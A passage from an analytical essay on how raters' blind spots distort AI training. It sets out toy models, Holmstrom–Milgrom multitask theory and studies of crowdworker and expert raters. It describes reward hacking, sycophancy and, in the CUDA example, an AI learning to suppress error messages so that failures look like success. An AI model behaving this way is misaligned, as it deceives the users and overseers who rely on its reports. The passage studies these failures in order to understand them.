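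Suppose the effort the model puts into the two qualities adds up to 1, since an answer has limited room and the model has limited computation. With k = 0.2, a unit of effort earns one point if it goes into warmth and 0.6 if it goes into sound advice. Training for the score therefore puts all the effort into warmth, which gives a true value of 1, whereas putting it all into sound advice would give 3. Training switches to sound advice once k rises above 1/3, so increasing the share of the hard quality that a rater notices from 30% to 40% changes the answer from the worst possible to the best.

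This abruptness comes from assuming that the tenth reassuring phrase is worth as much as the first. Diminishing returns are more realistic, and replacing e and h with their logarithms is a simple way to include them:

true value = ln e + 3 ln h

score = ln e + 3k ln h

The score is now highest when 3k/(1 + 3k) of the effort goes to the hard quality. The true values below are negative because the logarithm of a fraction is negative, and only the differences between them matter.

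| Fraction of h the rater notices (k) | Share of effort on h | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −2.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | −3.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | −6.25 |

A rater who misses half of the hard quality does little damage here. The loss grows quickly once the rater misses most of it.

These figures all compare the trained model with an ideal one, not with the model before training. If the starting model split its effort equally, its true value was −2.77, and training for the k = 0.2 score lowers it to −3.41 even as the score rises. If the starting model put only a tenth of its effort into sound advice, its true value was −7.01, and the same training raises it to −3.41. An imperfect rater can improve a model that starts out bad enough. So evidence that a trained model neglects accuracy doesn't establish that training made it less accurate.

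### When both qualities improve

Without the fixed budget, the two qualities no longer have to compete. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, and e and h vary independently across answers, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rater, still with k = 0.2, keeps the answer with the highest score. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. This gives an average rise in h of 0.91, compared with 1.68 if the rater had chosen by true value.

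The rater notices only a fifth of the hard quality but still gets more than half of the possible improvement in it. Even a rater with k = 0 would, on average, leave h unchanged.

Selection makes the hard quality worse only if answers that are better on e tend to be worse on h, strongly enough to outweigh what the rater does notice about h. With k = 0.2, this happens when the correlation between e and h is below −0.6. At −0.3, choosing the top-rated of 16 answers still raises h by 0.53. At −0.8, it lowers h by 0.56, and true value falls slightly even though e improves a lot.

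Which of these cases is closest to reality depends on the quality being judged and on how good the model already is. Understanding the question better probably makes an answer both clearer and more accurate. Sounding confident, however, competes directly with honest hedging, because admitting doubt makes an answer sound less sure. Trade-offs between qualities also become harder to avoid as a model improves. A clumsy answer can get better in every respect at once, but an answer that already uses its space well can add reassurance only by leaving something out.

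### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists had already studied this competition in workplaces. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer (the principal) who wants a worker (the agent) to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and concentrate on the basic skills on the test.

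Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the answer turns on the teacher's costs. In the simplest version, where the test is precise or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of test performance is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of a little more basic skill and a little more higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra work on higher-order thinking rises as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ is positive if the tasks are substitutes, because time spent on one makes the other harder to fit in, and negative if they are complements, because work on one makes the other easier.

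With benefits of 1 and 3, as in the two-quality model, the best bonus is 1, the full value of the basic skills, if the tasks don't affect each other. If they are complements with a ratio of −0.2, the best bonus rises to 1.6, because rewarding the test also encourages the teaching that the test misses. If they are substitutes with a ratio of 0.2, it drops to 0.4. At a ratio of 0.5, the best bonus is −0.5, so the school would do best to penalise high test scores. The formula assumes that teachers do some of both kinds of teaching even without a bonus, which seems reasonable for most teachers.

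Homeowners hate delays, yet contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this with an extreme case, in which a builder can divide attention freely between speed, which the owner can measure, and care, which the owner can't. The job is worthless without any care, and the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for speed then draws all of the builder's attention to speed, so the best contract has no bonus. Commercial building contracts often do reward speed, which fits the theory because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

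Not all of this carries over to a model under training, which has no wage, no dislike of risk and no leisure to give up. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to train less hard on the quality that is easy to judge, for example with a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model. The distinction between substitutes and complements carries over more directly. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explicitly compares the way work on one task makes another easier or harder to the way dimensions of an AI's output constrain one another.

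Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask theory to AI training in full. They assume that quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, that training works, and that the model's resources are finite. They prove that the model then puts no more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer would want, and usually less. An uncovered dimension isn't always abandoned, because the model may already pursue the designer's goals to some extent. With w for a dimension's true importance, r for its weight in the reward, and λ for how far evaluation drives the model's behaviour, the effective weights are

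covered dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

uncovered dimension: (1 − λ)w

Setting λ = 0.8 and giving warmth its correct weight of 1 produces weights of 1 for e and 0.6 for h, the same as for the rater with k = 0.2, but for a different reason. Here nobody notices the hard quality, and any weight it keeps comes from the model's existing tendencies.

Wang and Huang divide each effective weight by the true one to get a "distortion index", which they say developers could compute before releasing a model. In the example, the index is 1 for warmth and 0.2 for sound advice. They also use the index to explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On their account, the reward gives too much weight to satisfaction if raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing wrong one.

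Wang and Huang state that a dimension with a higher index gets more effort, but this holds only if the dimensions are equally important. At k = 0.4, sound advice still has a lower index than warmth, yet it gets 55% of the effort because it matters three times as much. Computing the index also requires knowing how the reward responds to changes in accuracy, which requires answers whose accuracy someone has already established. This is affordable for a sample, but it means paying experts for checks that ordinary rating lacks. The theorem also shows less than the word "hacking" suggests, because it compares the trained model with an ideal and not with the model before training.

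Their other main result concerns agents, models that use tools such as browsers and code editors. Each tool adds something to judge, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 things to judge and 50 tools create at least 1,275. An evaluation that covered five of these per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 20% with 50. The count may exaggerate the problem, because their theory assumes that each thing to judge takes separate effort, while a single test of the finished work can catch failures in many pairs of tools at once.

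### Attributes that nobody put in the objective

When k is exactly zero in the logarithmic model, all effort goes to the easy quality, h falls to zero, and true value falls without limit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when this happens in general. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. Limited resources prevent every attribute from rising at once.

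Their first theorem says that if the robot's optimisation settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy score, so the optimisation would not yet have settled down.

How much harm that does depends on how low the minimum is. If an answer's layout can't get worse than plain text, neglecting it does little harm. The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. Diminishing returns are one natural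 way to meet the first condition.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts with 2 for each measured attribute and about 6.8 for each of the others, a total of 17.6. Shifting resources towards the measured attributes raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four values are 5. If the system continues until the omitted attributes reach zero, the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start. Further training on the same proxy may therefore not help, even if early training increased true value.

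They also identify two solutions. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. If a person can keep changing the proxy to favour whatever currently matters most, and the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast, each small step is an improvement. Both solutions require information a rater may not have. Holding accuracy constant, for example, requires a way to tell when it changes, and in the second solution the person observes the state of the world before choosing each new proxy. The model describes people who can't write down everything they care about but can see how it is going, which a rater can't do when a quality is hidden or absent.

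### Looking good to someone who sees only part

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study that situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater compares two records of what an AI did, each showing only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers the record that seems better on average given that belief. They prove that if the observations are deterministic, training on these choices favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, even with unlimited data. Side-by-side comparison does not prevent this, since the rater is already comparing the records that way.

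In the paper's main example, an AI installs software and the rater sees a log. The AI can run a command that suppresses error messages. If a program called CUDA doesn't appear in the log, either the AI never tried to install it or the installation failed and the AI hid the error.

In an invented example, a working installation is worth 6 points to the user, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know to fix it. If attempts succeed half the time, trying openly is worth 0.5 on average and trying with errors suppressed is worth 0. But if the rater thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of being a hidden failure and otherwise means no attempt, the rater will value that log at −0.6. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 2.7 on average and openness 0.5, so training teaches the AI to suppress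 errors. Openness would look better only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an AI's behaviour makes the rater overestimate its results by more, on average, than the truly best behaviour would, and so looks better to the rater. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

Its counterpart, overjustification, occurs when an AI gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating it. For example, installing a program called NumPy normally produces no message when it succeeds, so a suspicious rater may think the AI skipped the job. Training then favours a setting that prints a long log to prove the work was done, even though the user would rather not have the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work. The supervisor is better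 informed, but the project suffers because a fifteen-minute account would have left time to plan the next steps.

If the behaviour that looks best isn't the behaviour that is best, at least one of these failures must occur. This follows from an identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The behaviour that training favours has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best behaviour, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. In the invented example, the apparent value of 2.7 is a true value of 0 plus 2.7 points of overestimation.

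The theorem doesn't predict which failure will occur or how large it will be. Both depend on the rater's beliefs, with trusting raters leading to inflation and suspicious ones to padding. Small simulations with an artificial rater matched the predicted switching point in the CUDA example, and in all but four cases in the NumPy example. These results check the algebra but aren't evidence about real people. Lang and colleagues also tried building the rater's beliefs into the training method as a remedy.

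The gap would disappear if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaved. They would know that it always suppresses errors, and would score a log that shows no errors at −6. Real raters base their expectations on earlier versions of the model, or on software in general, while training keeps changing the model they are rating.

### Why more raters cure random error but not a shared blind spot

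In every model so far, the rater has had a consistent fault. People also make random errors, which can do as much harm in the short run. We can return to the 16 answers with independent qualities and suppose that raters give the hard quality its full weight, but each adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3, nearly as large as the real differences in value between answers.

| Raters' error | Average rise in e | Average rise in h |
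|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| Random, one rater | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| Random, average of 100 raters | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| Notice a fifth of h, any number of raters | 1.51 | 0.91 |

A single erratic rater produces a slightly smaller gain in true value than the consistent raters who miss most of the hard quality (4.1 against 4.2). But, as with the contractors who chose at random, the error weakens the signal without changing its direction, so the hard quality still improves three times as much as the easy one. Averaging also reduces the error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so using 100 erratic raters cuts it from 3 to 0.3 and the result is almost perfect. Averaging does not help with the raters who notice a fifth of h, because they all leave out the same 2.4h.

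The same holds for choices between pairs. Lang and colleagues restate an earlier proof that if raters see everything and their inconsistency follows the Bradley-Terry formula, enough comparisons recover the true values exactly, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. If raters see only part of what happened, the comparisons equally exactly recover how good the behaviour looked to them.

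Averaging ratings reduces error only to the extent that raters' errors are independent. Raters who follow the same instructions, have the same few minutes and lack the same expertise tend to make the same mistakes. Yudkowsky has described rater errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", and argued that a model that learned human ratings perfectly would learn the errors too.

The online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses how much this matters. One participant doubts that slightly and predictably biased ratings could be catastrophic. The other agrees that a small error is harmless if it is small everywhere. For example, if every score is within 0.1 of the true value, the option with the highest score can be at most 0.2 worse than the best one. On this view, the danger comes from regions where ratings are wildly wrong, because an optimiser that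 searches widely enough will find them.

The sceptic offers a more everyday example. At the age of 20 they tried to maximise the number of pages they read each day, and drifted towards light, quick books. Pages were easy to count, but the count left out depth, and reading more pages came at the expense of reading deeper books.

The dialogue also describes how training can steer a model towards its raters' mistakes, even if those mistakes are rare at first. Training reinforces misleading answers that get past the rater and discourages those the rater catches, so the ones that remain are increasingly ones this rater can't catch. Collecting all the ratings in advance stops the model from adapting to the raters themselves, but the model then adapts to the reward model trained on their ratings.

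## Experiments on which qualities raters detect

In the models above, the effect of training depends on k, the fraction of a hard quality that raters notice. Experiments on raters measure quantities close to k, such as how many errors of a given kind people catch and how far those errors lower their scores. In an early experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a single overall score, of the sort developers train on, reflects the errors that matter.

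### Ten kinds of error

They chose ten errors that would count against almost any response. A response could be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive or off topic. It could refuse a reasonable request, ignore formatting instructions, contradict itself, or claim abilities a chatbot lacks, such as making a phone call. It could state something false, or misrepresent information in the request, for example by changing a figure from an article the user wanted summarised.

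The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. Crowdworkers answered yes or no for each kind of error. Other crowdworkers, who never saw the list of errors, rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The error-checkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But at 60p per pair of responses, their median pay of more than £13 an hour implies that they typically spent under three minutes on each pair.

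Raters' agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. False statements take more work to find than refusals. Raters can also agree and still be wrong, because they can all miss the same errors.

Hosking and colleagues then used a lasso regression, which sets the weakest effects to zero, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered it, but by much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but these were also the rarest, so this is weak evidence that they don't affect the score.

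The penalty for factual errors may be small because the people who gave the overall scores didn't notice the errors, rather than because they don't mind them. The record of errors also came from crowdworkers, and if they missed many, the regression will underestimate how much a real error lowers the overall score.

Another test suggests that raters used their general opinion of a response to judge what they couldn't check. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the properly matched response more than 97% of the time. They correctly gave the mismatched responses lower marks for relevance and for faithfulness to the request. A mismatch doesn't make a response less factual, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked the mismatched responses as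 less factual and more self-contradictory, though not as more repetitive or worse formatted. This looks like the attribute substitution that Kahneman and Frederick described.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues suspected that a confident tone would have a similar effect. They collected 1,500 more responses, some from models with hidden instructions to write in a particular style. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before, and the three researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing an error.

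| Style | False statement: crowdworkers | False statement: researchers | Misrepresents request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

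Crowdworkers thought the cautious responses were the least factual and the authoritative ones the most factual. The researchers found that the cautious responses were more factual than the authoritative ones. They found errors in authoritative text at eleven times the crowdworkers' rate, but in cautious text at less than twice the crowdworkers' rate. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

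The researchers' percentages come from only about 50 to 60 responses per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly 6 responses versus 14 and could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The gap between them and the crowdworkers is harder to dismiss because it appears in every row and for both kinds of error.

Misrepresentation is the more informative of the two errors because raters can detect it without outside knowledge, by comparing the summary with the article on the screen. Crowdworkers still marked about a third as many of these errors as the researchers did, so lack of expertise can't fully explain the gap. They had little time to check each summary line by line.

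Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Raters may have rewarded confidence, or good answers may simply sound more confident. Assertiveness and quality scores do not always rise together, since one model in the study, Cohere's Command 52B, wrote less assertively than others but earned similar quality scores.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that tone made little difference to how 115 lay people judged medical advice. But the participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when the researchers had labelled its wording tentative, so the contrast may have been too mild to test whether tone matters.

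### Longer explanations

Plainer expressions of doubt do affect people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. The models' confidence ranged from near certainty to close to guessing, and they got between 50% and 63% of the questions right.

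The main measure was how often a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored 59% or 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 75% and 78%. The models' internal states therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

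In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the answers. People trusted answers that opened with "I am not sure" much less than those that opened with "I am sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People trusted the long explanations most and the shortest versions least, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (54%) than with the shortest versions (57%).

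Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model in 39%.

Participants separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately when the wording of the explanation matched the model's real uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this match by keeping only the ratings in which a doubtful explanation happened to go with low internal confidence, or a firm one with high confidence. People seem able to use an expression of doubt when it reflects the model's confidence, but they can't tell from one answer whether it does.

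### Lay people judging professional advice

The ibuprofen question needs medical knowledge, and several teams have tested how lay people respond to answers to such questions. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions from a website where doctors reply to the public. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI answers. The researchers then showed each of 96 people ten answers without naming the source, drawn from a set of 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate AI answers and 30 answers from the website's doctors.

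Participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate AI answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. On average, they rated the inaccurate AI answers 4.06 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the doctors' answers 3.85. They were about equally willing to follow the advice in each case.

Those figures probably understate how well lay people judge accuracy. An AI answer counted as inaccurate if three of the physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so 87% isn't strictly a false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right. Participants also rated their understanding of the doctors' replies at 3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for both kinds of AI answer. They could judge clarity for themselves, which may explain part of their preference for the AI answers.

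*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller comparison, in which five physicians and ten lay people rated several commercial models' answers to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people rated all the models favourably and hardly distinguished between them. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians scored higher on accuracy and completeness tended to be harder for lay people to understand. But for Gemini, the answers that physicians scored as more accurate tended to be the ones lay people trusted more. Fifteen raters are too few to establish which pattern is typical.

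Denecke and Gabarron provide the best evidence that lay people can detect bad medical advice. Their participants read ten accurate and five inaccurate replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. On average, 75% agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. The inaccurate reply most often judged accurate, by 36% of participants, was about a headache with visual disturbance. Participants also trusted inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale.

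These people did so much better partly because the study used common complaints, which most adults know something about, whereas the website's questions included how to treat air trapped under the skin and how cannabis interacts with a pacemaker. The researchers also produced the inaccurate replies by asking an AI system for inaccurate advice, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones. No clinician checked which replies were accurate. Even so, the result fits Hsee's point that evaluability depends on the judge as well as the attribute.

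Legal advice raises the same difficulty. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. The model's language was more complex, averaging 72 on a standard readability index against 57 for the lawyers. The paper suggests that readers may have taken complexity for quality, but it did not test this, and the preference would be reasonable if the model's advice was good.

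In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), lawyers reviewed other chatbot transcripts and found the legal advice often poor and sometimes likely to harm the person asking. The two papers together suggest that lay people like advice that lawyers would reject, but neither study had both groups judge the same advice.

In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. More than half of these people said they had recognized the errors by their poor content. That method can only catch errors that read badly, which helps explain how others go unnoticed. One participant who was unsure wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

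### Impressions of a whole model

Users also form opinions of a model over many exchanges, which may give them more chances to notice its mistakes. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 or from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Participants used it to reproduce a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, they read a web page that described a model and showed its scores next to those of others in its family. A third of participants read about the model they would use, a third about a stronger model and the rest about a weaker one.

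The page gave participants reference information about the model, and for two-thirds of them it was false. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model and not on the description.

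Participants' opinions of the model changed between the start and the end, but the change was not reliably related to the quality of their work. The regression coefficients were −0.01 on one scale of perceived intelligence or usefulness and 0.11 on the other, neither clearly different from zero. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted the change well (0.47 and 0.50), and so did the growth in their confidence about working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

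This is weaker evidence against users' judgement than it appears. Someone who rightly expects a strong model, and gets one, has no reason to change their mind however good the work is. Asking "Did it meet your expectations?" is also close to asking whether people's opinion went up or down. The gap that remained after three tasks is more persuasive, because people who had read about a stronger model were, on average, using weaker models than people who had read about a weaker one. Each person used only one model, so they had little except the web page to compare it with. The tasks were also open-ended, and GPT-5 scored the results, though its scores matched human ratings about as well as human ratings matched each other.

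### Do experts catch what others miss?

If raters lack knowledge, one remedy is to hire people who have it. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested this on chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers checked the answers section by section for factual errors. GPT-5 then checked the same sections. Where reviewers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, a new medical expert read the section and the earlier comments, then decided whether the section contained an error.

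A single reviewer caught 21% of the errors in the resulting answer key. Reviewers seldom raised false alarms, since 87% of the sections they flagged contained an error.

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% |
| Students in medical training | 22% | 89% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 80% |

The people with the most medical training caught the fewest errors. Cecil and Freedman note that students and AI researchers had to find at least one online source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. The groups also read different sections, so the ranking may be partly due to luck. But it doesn't support the idea that medical training can replace looking things up.

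The 21% figure depends on how the researchers built the answer key. The later experts sometimes counted invented citations and missing information as errors, which lowers the reviewers' score because they had been told not to bother checking citations. But the key contains almost no errors that every reviewer and GPT-5 missed, so the true share could be lower. GPT-5 caught 71%, but its score is inflated because its own flags supplied many of the sections that the experts later examined.

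Reviewers had also rated each whole answer for accuracy, and these overall ratings revealed even less about errors. The most common rating for answers of one or two sections with an error in every section was "fully accurate", the top rating. A rater who only picks the better of two answers also makes an overall judgment.

Cecil and Freedman found the same pattern when they tried the method on an existing set of medical answers that specialists had labelled. GPT-5 flagged sections that the specialists had passed, and new medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of them. Some of these errors were trivial or outside what the specialists had set out to find, but one concerned how much bleeding is normal after a test during pregnancy.

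### Where experts disagree

The experts who settled these disputes sometimes disagreed too. Two medical experts who judged the same section gave the same verdict 81% of the time, but nearly all of those shared verdicts were "error", so chance would have produced almost as much agreement. In 12% of their judgements, the experts said they would need to do more research.

Experts can agree on which answer is better without agreeing on what is wrong with the worse one. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions that staff had sent to a German hospital's drug information centre, about half of them involving drug interactions. Three doctors with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience compared the centre's answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. Their agreement was 0.943 out of 1 on which answer was better, but only 0.486 on whether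 an answer contained a factual error.

All three doctors preferred the centre's answers. Even the least experienced gave those answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information, and ChatGPT's a median of 2. When the gap is that large, a rater can pick the better answer without finding every mistake. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and better models make the choice harder. If two good answers differed in one dangerous detail, choosing between them would depend on the same judgement on which these doctors disagreed.

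Doctors' agreement is also low when they assess work that isn't a chatbot's. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians reviewed clinical care, and their agreement on whether it contained an error was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), pairs of experts sorting texts into categories agreed on 93% of the easier texts but on only 60% of those on which AI models had disagreed. Some of what looks like rater error may therefore be real uncertainty about the right answer.

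Knowing where an answer came from can also influence how an expert rates it. Shekar and colleagues found that six physicians who didn't know the source rated AI and doctors' answers about equally. Three other physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower for accuracy and completeness. The two groups were different people, so knowing the source may not be the only cause.

Seeing an AI's answer more often improves an expert's answer than worsens it, but it can do either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The AI's answers led them to correct 110 of their 215 mistakes and to abandon 23 of their 521 correct answers. A rater who sees the model's answer before forming a view is in the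 same position.

### Experts with more time

Most of these raters worked quickly, but *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) gave experts about five hours for each question. The company Sovrano AI recruited 47 people with experience in European finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 questions based on real cases. For each question, two of the experts graded answers from six leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

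On 33 questions that experts had also answered, graders who didn't know the source of each answer ranked the expert's first, ahead of the models' answers, 74% of the time. The test favoured the human answers because the experts had also written the questions and the grading checklists, and had revised the questions until an AI model did badly on them.

Even with five hours, two graders ranked the models' answers in only modestly similar orders. The rank correlation for their preferences was 0.34, meaning they agreed on the order of about two pairs in three. Agreement was somewhat higher, at 0.43, when the ranking came from a checklist of 5 to 10 points the answer should cover. Arnal and colleagues also asked for separate scores on five attributes. Across the models, reasoning received the lowest marks and communication some of the highest. The five scores tended to rise and fall together,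 possibly because better models are better at everything, or because a good general impression raised all five scores, as it did in the mismatched-answer test.

Two raters who choose different winners may see different things in the answers or weigh the same things differently. To separate these possibilities, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 AI judges to compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes. With two unreliable judges excluded, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. Seven people judged 21 disputed pairs and agreed on 93% of attribute comparisons but only 58% of winners. Much disagreement about overall quality may therefore come from differing priorities.

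The average hides the results for the attributes that matter most here. AI judges that chose different winners agreed 92% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate and 66% on which reached the correct final answer. Coin flips would agree 50% of the time. Oddly, the judges agreed 89% of the time on which answer contained more hallucination, which is nearly the same question as factual accuracy. Cao and colleagues measured only agreement, so the 89% figure does not show that the judges were right.

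### Attribute by attribute

Completeness needs different evidence, because a rater can't find an omission by checking what an answer contains. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, against criteria that physicians had written for medical questions. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the summaries lost, and false statements for 11%. The summaries passed a general check for false statements 93% of the time, but where physicians had predicted a specific, potentially harmful error, the summaries made it in one case in five. A reader who looked only for mistakes would have passed most of these summaries, including many that left out something important.

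The table summarizes the evidence. The last column gives the main reason an attribute is hard to judge, using the earlier distinction between values that are unfamiliar, hidden until someone does extra work, or absent from the output. "Open" means the experiments leave the question unanswered.

| Attribute | How well raters judge it | Study | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Well: agreement of 0.94 | Hosking and colleagues | None |
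| Fluency | Open: only about 1% of texts had errors | Hosking and colleagues | None expected |
| Format | Fairly well: crowdworkers' error rates within 5 points of the researchers' | Hosking and colleagues | Usually none |
| Relevance | Fairly well: error rates within about 4 points, and raters caught mismatched responses | Hosking and colleagues | Usually none |
| Completeness | Open for lay raters; physicians' criteria reveal many omissions | *Does the Citation Matter?* | Hidden |
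| Factual accuracy | Poorly: one reviewer caught 21% of confirmed errors | Cecil and Freedman | Hidden |
| | Better for common medical complaints | Denecke and Gabarron | Partly familiar |
| Faithfulness to a source | Poorly: crowdworkers marked 5% of responses, researchers 15% | Hosking and colleagues | Hidden |
| Calibration (whether stated confidence matches accuracy) | Open: people trust confident wording, but nobody asked them to rate calibration | Steyvers and colleagues | Absent from a single answer |
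| Reasoning validity | Open: experts gave scores, with no independent check on them | Arnal and colleagues | Hidden |

The evidence for five of the nine attributes comes from one study of crowdworkers, who typically spent under three minutes on each pair of responses and had no personal stake in the answers. The models in that study date from 2023, and Shekar and colleagues used an even older model. Newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of their mistakes would be subtle, but we can't confirm that from these experiments. Hosking and colleagues expected selected, trained and motivated raters to do better than crowdworkers. They may be right, but Cecil and Freedman's reviewers were employees and research collaborators who worked over several months, and they still missed about four errors in five.

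## Experiments on how the question is put to raters

Developers can ask raters to score answers one at a time or to choose between two. If Hsee's results carry over, attributes that are hard to judge should count for more when raters see two answers side by side, as the number of entries did for students who saw both dictionaries.

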